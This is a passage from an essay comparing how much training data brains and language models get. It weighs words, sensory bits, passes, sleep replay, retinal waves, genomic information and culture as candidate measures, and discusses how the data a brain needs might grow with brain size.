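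It also made training data harder to count, because teams could train on the same text as many times as they liked. The winner went through it hundreds of times, though Wilcox and colleagues later found that most of the benefit came in the first 20 rounds. A network that reads 100 million words 20 times has processed two billion, so the size of its training data depends on whether repeats count. The same question arises for a brain that replays its memories.

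Counting only words leaves out most of a child's waking life. At 160 words a minute, a comfortable narration speed, 100 million words take about 10,400 hours, or 15% of the waking hours in 12 years. By this measure, the child gets no training data in the other 85%. Frank lists other sensory input among his possible explanations for why children need so little language, along with inherited knowledge and people talking *with* children rather than just near them.

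Counting words doesn't work for other species. A wild chimpanzee hears no words, so its total is zero, and no exponent can connect zero with 100 million. A family dog hears much of the same talk as the family's toddler, but nobody would count that as tens of millions of words of training data for the dog. Researchers have applied information theory to animal calls, as *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* notes, and a common scale for calls and speech may be possible. But that scale would only measure messages between animals, and most of what a young rat learns about tunnels, food and cats doesn't come from messages.

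### A token or a pass?

One way around this is to ask what serves as a token in a brain, whatever the species. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, took up this question in an online discussion of brains and networks, starting with a chart of how language models' performance depends on their parameters and tokens. Extrapolated, the chart implied that a network with 10¹⁵ parameters, about the high estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, would need roughly 10¹⁵ data points before it did much better than a smaller one. At one data point a second, the billion seconds in Cotra's lifetime estimate would supply only a millionth of that.

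Kokotajlo saw three possible explanations. The brain might take in a million data points a second, which seemed like a lot to him. The genes might make up for the missing data. Or the chart might apply only to simple networks that start blank.

Another participant replied that the match of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ was an accident of the chart's unit, the token. Language models of the time took in a thousand or more tokens in one pass, meaning one trip of an input through the network. If data were counted in passes, the same network would need only about 10¹² data points, and the experiments behind the chart fit both counts equally well. He was pessimistic about anyone working out what a brain's data point is, and didn't argue that it is a pass. He thought the ratio of data to parameters could differ vastly between systems anyway.

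Kokotajlo then tried both units on the brain. For tokens, he multiplied 10⁷ bits a second by 10⁹ seconds to get 10¹⁶, ten times the 10¹⁵ required. For passes, he used the fastest rate at which neurons fire, 250 to 1,000 times a second, which gave between 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 10¹² over the same period, close to the 10¹² required. On either count the brain seemed to have about enough data. He suggested that people may not learn much more efficiently than networks, and may only seem to because they draw on earlier experience, as the learner driver does.

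The suggestion may be right, but these sums do little to support it. The sum for tokens compares bits with tokens, which is a small problem because picking one token out of GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 16 bits, and dividing 10¹⁶ by 16 still leaves about 6 × 10¹⁴. The sum for passes has a bigger problem, because a neuron firing is only one step in a pass. An input has to get through a long chain of neurons before a person can respond to it, and simple reactions take about a fifth of a second. At five passes a second, a billion seconds contain 5 × 10⁹ passes, which is 200 times too few. Kokotajlo acknowledged that his result depended on using the maximum firing rate, and that the average is closer to once a second.

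Both sums rely on the assumption that a ratio measured on text-predicting networks also holds for brains. It would help to know how often a brain compares what it expected with what happened and adjusts its synapses accordingly, as a network does at every token, but nobody knows this.

Sensory bits may be a reasonable measure of what there was to learn from, but they don't work as the token count in the formula for a network's compute. The formula assumes that every token uses every parameter, but an eye sends ten million bits in a second, and a typical synapse passes on at most about one signal in that time. Putting 10¹⁵ synapses and 10¹⁶ sensory bits into the formula gives 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, tens of millions of times Cotra's lifetime estimate.

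### One childhood in nine units

The table applies these rates to one person from birth to age 18, awake for 16 hours a day. The visual figures are for one eye, because the other sees nearly the same scene.

| Unit | Rate per second | Total by age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits from the cones | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Bits in the optic nerve, maximum | 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bits in the optic nerve, natural scenes | 9 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
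| Bits into the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Passes, at the fastest firing rates | 250 to 1,000 | 9 × 10¹⁰ to 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Bits of deliberate behaviour | 10 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Passes, at the speed of simple reactions | 5 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Words heard and read | varies | 2 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁸ |
| Waking hours | – | 10⁵ |

The totals span almost 13 orders of magnitude, partly just because they use different units. Unlike kilometres and millimetres, words and optic nerve bits have no fixed conversion factor, since one child can hear ten times as many words as another without seeing any more.

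So people learn from far less data than language models when the data is measured in words, but not when it is measured in visual bits. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, even at a generous 20 bits each, and an 18-year-old's optic nerve has carried ten times that. Jacob Cannell agrees on both counts. He estimates that a person gets about 10¹⁵ bits of low-value sensory data and about 10¹⁰ bits of much higher-value language. He thinks the sensory data helps with the language, but only to a limited extent. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, and so missed nearly all the visual bits in the table, yet she learned language through touch and took a university degree. One remarkable person can't establish what a typical brain needs, but her case is some evidence against the view that the quantity of visual data explains human intelligence.

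### Does the rate grow with brain size?

Between animals, the spread of 13 orders of magnitude matters less than r, the exponent of the rate.

r is probably close to zero for passes. Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain, so if anything a pass takes longer. Almost nobody has studied r for behaviour. Zheng and Meister asked researchers who study fly vision and found no attempt to measure the information throughput of a whole fly. They used published recordings of tethered flies trying to turn with a moving scene to calculate a rate of 0.62 bits a second. A fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons and a human has 86 billion, so r would be about 0.2 if that rate covered all of a fly's behaviour. It covers only one dimension of steering, so r is presumably lower.

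Messages between neurons are the brain's own activity, not something it received from outside, so counting them as data counts brain size twice, once as size and again as data. A cortical neuron transmits about ten bits a second, so by this measure a brain with ten times the neurons would handle ten times the data, and r would equal 1 by definition.

Of the candidate measures, only sensory input has a good case for growing with brain size. A guinea pig has about 240 million neurons. A human has some 360 times as many, and ten times as many fibres in each optic nerve. If every fibre carries the same amount, the rate of visual input grows as N to the power r, with r about 0.4. If waking time also grew as the square root of N, for example, total visual data would grow as N to the power 0.9 rather than 0.5, almost in proportion to the number of neurons.

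This result does not hold when a third species, the macaque, is included. A macaque's optic nerve has about as many fibres as a human's, although its brain has less than a tenth of the neurons, so r between those two species is roughly zero. The number of fibres seems to depend more on how an animal uses its eyes than on the size of its brain.

The extra fibres also carry a lot of repetition, because neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike. An eye with more fibres mainly adds fine detail, which was much fainter than coarse structure in the films that Koch and colleagues used. Zheng and Meister also note that the statistics of natural images are nearly the same in every part of the visual field, so each new patch of retina receives input with much the same regularities as the patches next to it. A street photographed with ten times the pixels still contains the same number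 of cars, although the added detail can be useful, for example for reading a number plate.

For vision, 0.4 looks like an upper limit on r, and a value near zero is easier to defend. The other senses could differ, but without comparable measurements across species there is little reason to give them a higher figure. Larger brains may still get much more data than small ones, but most of the difference would have to come from learning for longer.

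## Replay in sleep and brain activity before birth

Hours and sensory bits both measure what reaches a brain from outside while the animal is awake. Brains also learn from activity they generate themselves. A sleeping animal's brain replays the day's experiences, and a young mouse's eyes send signals to its brain before they open. If this activity counts as training data, counting only waking hours misses some of it.

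### What a second pass is worth

When a network is trained on the same text more than once, engineers count both the number of unique tokens, U, and the total number of tokens processed, U × R, where R is the number of epochs, or passes over the whole dataset. Training compute depends on the total processed, but the effective amount of training data lies somewhere between the two counts.

To find out where, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models on varying amounts of repeated text. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much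 as the repeated data:

effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))]

Training for four epochs is equivalent to having 3.7 times the unique data, 16 epochs to about 10.5 times, and 100 epochs to just under 16 times, with 16 times as the upper limit for any number of epochs.

Even that ceiling is too high, because the formula doesn't account for repetition making a model worse. Some of the models got worse partway through training, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) points out that Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of those runs before fitting the formula. In its own experiments, networks with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens of text, improved with repetition up to a point and then got worse because they had begun to overfit, learning the peculiarities of that text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere.

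Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs in networks that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a comparison ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

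When every network had the same text, the best number of epochs fell as networks grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at two billion, but it barely changed when the amount of unique text grew with the network. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that larger models overfit faster on repeated data. It reports that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, cuts overfitting by about 70%, so the limit on useful repetition depends partly on how the network is trained.

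If brains behaved like these networks, a larger brain with no more experience than a small one would gain less from going over it again. But we can't extrapolate from the networks to brains with much confidence, because those in Chai and Xiong's main experiment processed at least five tokens per parameter, while an 18-year-old human, at five passes a second, has had between two and twenty passes per *million* synapses.

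### Replay: more training or more data?

The best-known biological counterpart of a repeated epoch is replay in the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps to form new memories. When a rat runs along a track, different hippocampal neurons fire at different places, producing a sequence. Electrode recordings show that the neurons repeat this sequence when the rat rests or sleeps, much faster than during the run and sometimes in reverse.

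Replay happens during brief bursts of hippocampal activity. When experimenters interrupted these bursts in rats with small electrical pulses after training sessions, the rats learned mazes more slowly than rats that got pulses at other moments. Because both groups got pulses, brain injury probably doesn't explain the difference, though the bursts may contain other useful activity besides replay.

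Sleep also affects learning outside the hippocampus. If a kitten has one eye covered early in life, its visual cortex comes to respond more strongly to the other eye. According to *Roles for Sleep in Neural and Behavioral Plasticity*, keeping the kitten from non-REM sleep prevents this strengthening. Loss of REM sleep (the stage with rapid eye movements) also disrupts the change, perhaps by disrupting replay-like activity in the cortex. The kitten sees nothing new while asleep, so whatever sleep contributes must come from processing what it saw earlier.

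On one view, sleep adds training steps but no data, because replay repeats earlier experience. The opposing view counts some replay as new data, because hippocampal sequences sometimes join pieces of different runs into a route the rat has never taken.

Replaying routes an animal has never taken can be useful. A rat that has run from A to B and from B to C might learn during sleep that it can get from A to C. But what the rat knew already implied that route, and it can't learn by recombining old experiences that someone has since put a wall at B. Engineers do something similar when they add mirror images of photographs to a training set. Chai and Xiong tried a mild version with text, splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass, and it helped only when there was a lot of repetition.

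It seems best to count replay as part of a brain's training compute but not its unique data. Cotra's lifetime estimate includes time asleep, which is sensible for a measure of compute. An estimate of effective data could add something for replay, but if the ceiling of 16 is even roughly right for brains, the addition is small next to the 150,000-fold gap in words between a 12-year-old and Llama 3.

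The timing of replay could also matter. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next gave much worse results than cycling through all of it. A brain that replayed the day's events each night would follow the worse schedule unless it also replayed older memories.

### Larger brains sleep less

A mouse sleeps about 14 hours a day and an elephant about 3.5. Savage and West, in *Towards a Quantitative, Metabolic Theory for Mammalian Sleep*, explain the difference by supposing that sleep repairs damage that the brain's metabolism does during waking hours. The damage to each gram of brain is proportional to its metabolic rate times the hours awake, and the repair is proportional to the hours asleep. If the two balance,

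hours asleep ÷ hours awake ∝ metabolic rate per gram

A brain's total metabolic rate should grow roughly as its mass to the power ¾, so its rate per gram should fall roughly as mass to the power −¼, and the ratio of sleep to waking time should fall in the same way. In data on mammals, Savage and West found an exponent of −0.21 for this ratio (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.14), so the ratio is nearly 40% lower for a brain ten times heavier. REM sleep made up about 17% of total sleep on average, with no trend across body sizes.

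For training data, this cuts both ways. Take the mouse's first litter at two months and the elephant's first calf at 12 years, and assume that both animals sleep as much in youth as they do as adults:

| Up to first birth | Mouse | Elephant | Elephant ÷ mouse | Implied data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours awake | 610 | 90,000 | 147 | 0.6 |
| Hours asleep | 850 | 15,000 | 18 | 0.35 |

The assumption seems reasonable for mice, since *Cortical parvalbumin neurons are responsible for homeostatic sleep rebound through CaMKII activation* reports no significant change in their daily sleep between weaning and adulthood. But elephant calves probably sleep more than their mothers.

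An elephant thus gets more waking experience, relative to a mouse, than their ages alone would suggest, but it has far less sleep to replay each hour of it. A mouse sleeps 1.4 hours per waking hour and an elephant 0.17, about an eighth as much. Unless an elephant's brain replays eight times as much per hour of sleep, each of its experiences gets fewer repeats than a mouse's. Counting replay as data would therefore lower the exponent from 0.6 towards 0.35.

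All this assumes that hours of sleep indicate how much replay occurs, which they may not. Scientific American's *The Brain May Disassemble Itself in Sleep* describes a rival account in which sleep weakens connections throughout the brain, leaving room to strengthen some of them again the next day. The comparison between species can't settle what sleep is for either. Savage and West note that their equation takes the same form whether the brain spends its sleep reorganising connections or repairing damage.

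In *Unraveling why we sleep*, Cao, Herman and colleagues (2020) used data from children to try to tell whether sleep serves for repair or for reorganising the brain. If sleep is for repair, the share of REM sleep should stay constant as the brain grows, but up to the age of about 2.4 years it fell as brain mass to the power −0.6. REM time per waking hour fell with an exponent of −1.0, within the range of −1.2 to −0.4 that they had predicted if the brain reorganises itself during REM sleep. They concluded that sleep serves mainly for reorganisation and learning before that age and mainly for repair afterwards.

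If so, most of the sleep in a human childhood adds little training. This is uncertain because the predicted range was wide, and Cao and colleagues had to combine several separate studies, reading many of the values off published graphs. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Say the Purpose of Sleep Shifts During the ‘Terrible Twos’* reports that the team did not find the sudden change in rats, rabbits or guinea pigs. The clearest recordings of hippocampal replay also come from non-REM sleep in adult rats, so learning in sleep can't be confined to REM sleep in infancy.

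### Signals from closed eyes

A mouse opens its eyes about two weeks after birth. Before that, waves of activity spread across its retinas, roughly one a minute for much of the time. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* dates the first of these retinal waves to the sixteenth day after conception, a few days before birth, and divides them into three stages that depend on different cells and chemical signals. Ackman, Burbridge and Crair (2012), in *Retinal waves coordinate patterned activity throughout the developing visual system*, found that the waves also shape activity further along the visual pathway.

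In an experiment published in *Science* in 2021, Ge and colleagues recorded retinal waves in newborn mice and measured their direction. Between the eighth and eleventh days after birth, the waves tended to cross the retina from the side nearer the temple to the side nearer the nose. Walking forward with open eyes produces the same pattern, because the scene moves past the mouse from front to back and the lens flips the image. The direction of the waves depended on inhibition from starburst amacrine cells, which an adult retina uses to detect motion. When Ge and colleagues disrupted that direction over a longer period, neurons in the midbrain responded differently to moving images after the eyes opened. Williams's news report, *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision*, described the waves as, in effect, letting the pups practise motion detection.

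One interpretation of this result is that retinal waves are synthetic data, the engineering term for training examples generated by a program. The young brain would inherit the program through evolution and train on its output until real images arrived. Simulations show that a learning system can benefit from such input. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) applied a learning rule that extracts slowly changing features to simulated waves, and obtained features resembling those of cells in the visual cortex. *ReWaRD* (2023) reports that artificial networks gained about as much from early training on simulated waves as from a current pretraining method.

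On a rival view, the waves are a by-product of development, because neurons inevitably fire as they connect to one another. A milder version holds that growing circuits need some activity but that its pattern doesn't matter. *Glutamatergic Retinal Waves*, a 2016 review, called for experiments that change the pattern of the late waves without changing the amount of activity. Ge and colleagues partly did this, and their result counts against both versions, at least for motion detection in the midbrain.

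The pattern of the waves doesn't fully explain how the retina itself develops. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction* describes mice that lacked the normal waves of the first week after birth. Their retinas could barely distinguish directions of horizontal motion, even though their later waves had the usual bias in direction. The paper concludes that how the early waves help "remains a mystery". Visual experience made little difference, so ordinary vision doesn't seem to replace the early waves.

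The waves contain very little data. One a minute for ten days comes to 14,400 waves. Describing where each one starts, how it spreads and where it stops might take 1,000 bits, which is a guess but probably not a low one. The total would then be about 14 million bits, which a guinea pig's optic nerve carries in 16 seconds of ordinary seeing. A small amount of well-chosen data can still be valuable, especially while circuits are forming, but it can't account for much of what an adult animal knows about the world. The waves' regularities come from circuits that the genome helps to build, so anyone who counts inherited information separately risks counting them twice.

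### Do longer pregnancies give larger brains more?

Infant mammals also twitch in REM sleep, and *Evolutionary Origin of Distinct NREM and REM Sleep* describes the common view that feedback from the twitches helps to build the circuits for sensation and movement. In humans, much of this happens in the womb. An early form of REM sleep dominates the last weeks of pregnancy, according to *Sleep and brain evolution across the human lifespan*.

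Larger brains take longer to develop, so they could spend longer generating this kind of activity. If the activity fills the same developmental stages in every species, its duration should grow roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, as the length of the whole developmental schedule does between mouse and human. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* reports about one retinal wave a minute across several vertebrates, so a longer period would also mean more waves. The extra waves needn't give the brain much more to learn, because they would come from the same generator and have much the same regularities.

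The length of pregnancy is a poor guide to how much of this activity a brain gets, because species are born at different stages of brain development. *Rapid Eye Movement Sleep during Early Life* reports that rats and cats are born with immature brains and develop their sleep patterns largely after birth, while chimpanzees and sheep are born with patterns close to an adult's. Mice also have most of their retinal waves after birth. Pregnancy is only slightly longer in humans than in chimpanzees, at about nine months compared with eight. Since the human brain has three times as many neurons, pregnancy length grows as neuron count to the power of about 0.1 between these two species.

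The time before sight or birth is also a much smaller share of a long youth than of a short one. A mouse's eyes are closed for about two weeks, nearly a quarter of the two months before its first litter. A human pregnancy is only about 4% as long as the 19 years from birth to a typical first child. Counting hours of self-generated activity would therefore increase the mouse's total proportionally more than the human's, and reduce the larger brain's advantage.

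## What evolution and other people supply

The counts so far begin in the womb at the earliest. But a newborn brain isn't blank, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches, so some people argue that evolution did most of the brain's training. On this view, evolution corresponds to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. A lifetime is only the fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts the model to a particular job.

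### Evolution as pretraining

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth and a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months, which leaves little time to gather data. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs burrows like those of its biological parents.

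Zador describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal adjusts its synapses during its life. In the outer loop, natural selection changes the genome across generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. Both loops extract regularities from the world. Training a network from random parameters has to do the work of both, so he thinks "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning" does. *The Genomic Code* (2024) draws the same contrast, treating the genome as a compressed model that each new individual inherits.

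Evolution can pick up only what stays true for many generations. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

Cotra's evolution hypothesis puts a number on the work done in the outer loop. She supposed that the average ancestor since the first neurons was tiny, with a nervous system that did about as much computation as a nematode worm's, or 10⁴ FLOP/s. That is roughly one operation a second for each of the worm's 7,000 or so synapses. She assumed about 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, and rounded a billion years of evolution to 10¹⁶ seconds:

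10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that this covers the animals' neurons but not their surroundings, which anyone re-running evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates of the computation needed to simulate the surroundings, from 10⁴⁵ FLOP, based on a thermodynamic argument, to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. It also lists an increase of up to a factor of a million because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, and only a planet where it evolved has anyone to make the estimate.

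The missing surroundings matter less for a comparison with AI training, because GPT-3's compute figure also leaves out the world that its text describes.

A bigger problem is that 10⁴¹ FLOP measures computation, not data. Cotra's assumptions imply 10³⁷ seconds of animal experience, but very little of it can affect the outer loop. However much happens to a worm in its life, selection depends on how many offspring it leaves, and that number carries a few bits of information at most. If all the experience counted as training data, the roughly 4 × 10⁸ waking seconds of a human childhood would be a negligible part of the total.

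Evolutionary experience also can't explain much of the difference between living mammals. All their lineages are equally old, and humans and mice had the same ancestors until about 80 or 90 million years ago. According to Zador, the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place before then. Evolutionary training therefore has a data exponent of 0 when measured in years, and probably a negative one when measured in generations, because small animals breed sooner.

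### A limit of 750 megabytes

How much of this history can reach a newborn depends on how much the genome can hold. A human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each letter holds 2 bits, and the total is 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. (Zador rounds this up to 1 gigabyte.)

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, then:

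37 bits × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of its DNA were used to specify the brain's wiring, and the figure doesn't include the strength of each connection.

Some animals have so few neurons that the limit doesn't apply to them. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a full list of its 7,000 connections would take about 58,000 bits. Its genome of 100 million letters could hold that list more than 3,000 times, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

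For mammals, the comparison with pretraining fails here. An engineer who fine-tunes GPT-3 starts with all 175 billion parameters, or 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A baby inherits no learned parameters, because its parents' learning didn't rewrite their DNA, which couldn't have held the result anyway. Byrnes makes a better comparison, between the genome and the code that an engineer writes before training starts. That code specifies how to connect the network, how to adjust its parameters and what to reward.

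Engineers have tried passing on only this kind of information. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), for example, evolves compact rules for changing connections instead of evolving the connections themselves.

Byrnes has also proposed where in the brain the inherited instructions are. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, does little that is useful at birth and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes much less during life. It provides reflexes and generates the reward signals that train the rest.

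Songbirds suggest how this could work. A young bird inherits the urge to copy but has to learn the song itself from an older bird. It memorises that bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons in its brain fire according to how close each note comes to the memory.

The essay cites some anatomical support for the division. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that most of the detailed instructions concern the steering subsystem, though the number of cell types in a region is only an indirect measure of how much genetic information it needs. The essay describes the theory's details as far from validated.

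### How much experience a short instruction can replace

A small genome can still greatly reduce the amount of data an animal needs. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. If the points lie on a straight line, the next number is 10, but a curve with five free parameters can pass through all four points and continue to 42 or any other number. It takes k + 1 points to determine a curve of degree k, so knowing that the curve is a line rather than one of degree 99 reduces the number of points needed from 100 to 2. That hint is only a few bits long, and it saves the same number of points on every later problem where it holds.

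A rat avoids the smell of fox urine even if it has never met a fox. The genetic information behind this can't take up much of the genome, but a rat that had to learn it from its own data might be killed by the first fox it met.

Inherited biases can also make ordinary experience more informative. Asterisk describes a 2012 model in which Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave a simulated infant a built-in detector for one thing setting another in motion. The mover is usually a hand, so the infant learns what hands look like. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, an infant that also has a built-in face detector can learn to tell where someone is looking. To train a system to do this, an engineer would normally have to pay people to label thousands of pictures of hands and eyes.

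Nobody has measured how much data inherited biases save an animal in total. The saving might be tenfold or a millionfold, so there is no sensible way to add an evolutionary contribution to a lifetime's hours or bits. It seems better to treat whatever an animal inherits as part of the learner, as engineers treat a network's design, and to count as data only what the animal then learns from. This also avoids counting retinal waves twice.

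### The same genome for a larger brain

Brains differ in size far more than genomes do. The table combines the synapse estimates used earlier with genome capacities, taking rats and chimpanzees to have genomes about as long as a human's, which is close to the truth:

| | Genome capacity | Synapses | Synapses per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2 × 10⁸ bits | 7,000 | 0.00004 |
| Rat | 6 × 10⁹ bits | 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹² | 30 to 300 |
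| Chimpanzee | 6 × 10⁹ bits | 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Human | 6 × 10⁹ bits | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 17,000 to 170,000 |

Each bit of a human genome has to cover about 500 times as many synapses as each bit of a rat's. This suggests that larger brains need more data, because an animal whose genome specifies less about each synapse must learn more from experience. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, use this reasoning to predict that animals under a tighter genomic limit will be more changeable after birth, but they have no new measurements to test the prediction.

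The premise that genomes don't grow with brains is sound. According to Zador, the human genome is about average for a mammal, and the marbled lungfish, which is not known for intelligence, has one more than 40 times as long. But the lungfish also shows that genomes can get much longer, so human ancestors could have evolved more room for wiring instructions if they had needed it. Zador suspects that the tight limit is useful because it favours general rules over detailed ones. Two species with equally long genomes could also devote very different amounts of them to the brain.

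The step from "not in the genome" to "learned" is harder to defend. Artificial networks start with random parameters, and a growing brain can also leave many of its connections to chance. If it doesn't matter which of two neighbouring neurons a fibre reaches, neither genes nor experience need to specify which one.

A short code can also specify a very large structure if the structure is regular. In Zador's simplest example, every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, and that one rule can specify the wiring of a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. The neocortex may be partly regular in this way. Neuroscientists have long speculated that it consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and the wiring of the visual cortex is much like that of the auditory cortex.

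Artificial networks provide a rough test. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a method that gives each neuron in a large network a barcode. A much smaller network, representing the genome, takes the barcodes of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the smaller network returns a distribution of likely strengths, and the program draws one from it at random. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) cites work in which networks that start with compact structure of this general sort match or beat oversized ones trained from scratch.

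So the premise about short codes holds where the solution to a task is regular. The barcode method still needs data, though, because someone has to train the large network in the usual way before compressing it. Some knowledge also can't be compressed. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, but a program that prints a telephone directory has to contain the names and numbers.

This weakens the argument from synapses per bit. A brain that doubles its cortex by copying the basic circuit needs hardly any new instructions, and the new half starts out as well specified as the old. But the copies can't inherit separate knowledge, so if one is to be used for recognising neighbours and another for finding the way home, most of the difference between them has to come from experience. A larger brain therefore has room for more data, but it needs more only to the extent that its extra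 circuits learn something the others don't. The exponent for the data brains need could be close to 0 if the extra circuits mostly duplicate existing ones, and close to 1 if each learns something different.

Large brains don't seem to be less capable than small ones at birth. A horse's brain weighs about 300 times as much as a rat's, but a colt walks on its first day, while a newborn rat is blind and can barely crawl. This difference largely reflects maturity at birth, since the colt has had 11 months in the womb and the rat three weeks. Still, the colt can walk even though it has hundreds of times more brain tissue to wire from a genome of about the same length.

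### Other people's experience

Humans also inherit culture, which doesn't pass through the genome. Cannell thinks it accounts for most of what separates people from chimpanzees. In his view, a chimpanzee trains only on its own life, while a human child trains on a compressed form of the experience of everyone who has ever lived. The effective amount of data then grows with the human population instead of staying constant. He argues that even if it grew much more slowly than the population, the result would be radically different from anything apes have.

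A child might hear that a certain mushroom is deadly. Other people learned this through years of foraging and, presumably, some deaths. The warning takes about five seconds and contains no more bits than any other five seconds of speech, but it can replace far more experience than most speech of that length. In this sense, culture makes a child's data denser without lengthening her childhood, and a count of her waking hours or of bits would not show the difference.

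But culture can pass only a limited amount of information to each child. At six characters a word and one bit a character, the 100 million words a child hears by age 12 come to 75 megabytes at most, a tenth of what the genome can hold. Even Cannell's higher estimate for language, 10¹⁰ bits, is only 1.25 gigabytes. Children also learn culture without words, by watching and by handling tools. Even so, a child receives only what a few hundred of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived thought worth passing on.

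The human population has grown roughly a thousandfold since farming began, but a childhood still has about the same number of hours. More people can find better things to teach a child, and they can specialise, so what a society knows can grow with its population, far faster than what any one member learns. Cannell's claim about effective data is therefore more plausible for humanity as a whole than for a single brain.

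Culture also can't explain why children need far fewer words than language models. A language model trains on the written record of the same culture, and gets much more of it than any child.

Culture is also awkward to fit into a data exponent, because how much of it a brain receives depends on language and contact with other people, which can change while brain size stays the same. A person who grew up without human contact would have roughly the usual number of synapses but almost none of the cultural data.

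### A simulation of brains and culture

Brain size and culture may still have evolved together, each making the other more useful. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) explores this with a simulation. It proposes that larger brains evolved because they can store and manage more useful knowledge, which an animal may work out alone (asocial learning) or get from others (social learning).

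The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, which at human generation lengths is five to six million years. Each individual inherits a brain size b, a probability s of learning socially, a probability v of learning from adults other than its parent, and some ability to pick the more knowledgeable adults. It then acquires an amount of knowledge k, which can't be greater than b. Its chance of dying before it reproduces is

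(b² ÷ 10,000) × e^(−λk/b)

where λ sets how much knowledge helps survival. An individual with a brain of size 50 and nothing in it has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 2 and the brain is full, the chance drops to about 3%. A large brain is a bad investment unless there is something to fill it with.

In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, an individual learns in two stages. In the first, it learns from its parent with probability s and otherwise learns alone. In the second, it learns alone with probability 1 − s, learns from an adult other than its parent with probability s × v, and otherwise learns nothing more. The researchers use s × v to represent the length of an extended juvenile period, reasoning that more learning from other adults should take more time.

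They varied how faithfully individuals copy one another, how well they learn alone and how much knowledge pays, and treated each outcome as a species. Brain size and the extended juvenile period were correlated as follows:

| Simulated species | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mainly social learners (s above 0.5) | 0.17 |
| Moderately social learners (s from 0.20 to 0.66) | −0.08 |
| Mainly asocial learners (s below 0.5) | −0.53 |
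| Highly asocial learners (s below 0.20) | −0.59 |

In the model, brain size correlates positively with the juvenile period only when the sample includes species that learn almost entirely from others, as humans do. Even then, brain size accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the juvenile measure. Muthukrishna and colleagues place capuchins and chimpanzees in the moderately social group, where the correlation is indistinguishable from zero, yet they cite a correlation of 0.61 between brain size and juvenile period in real primates. The model's correlations aren't strictly comparable with that figure, because the period it measures is closest to adolescence, the time between sexual maturity and reproduction, which few animals besides humans have.

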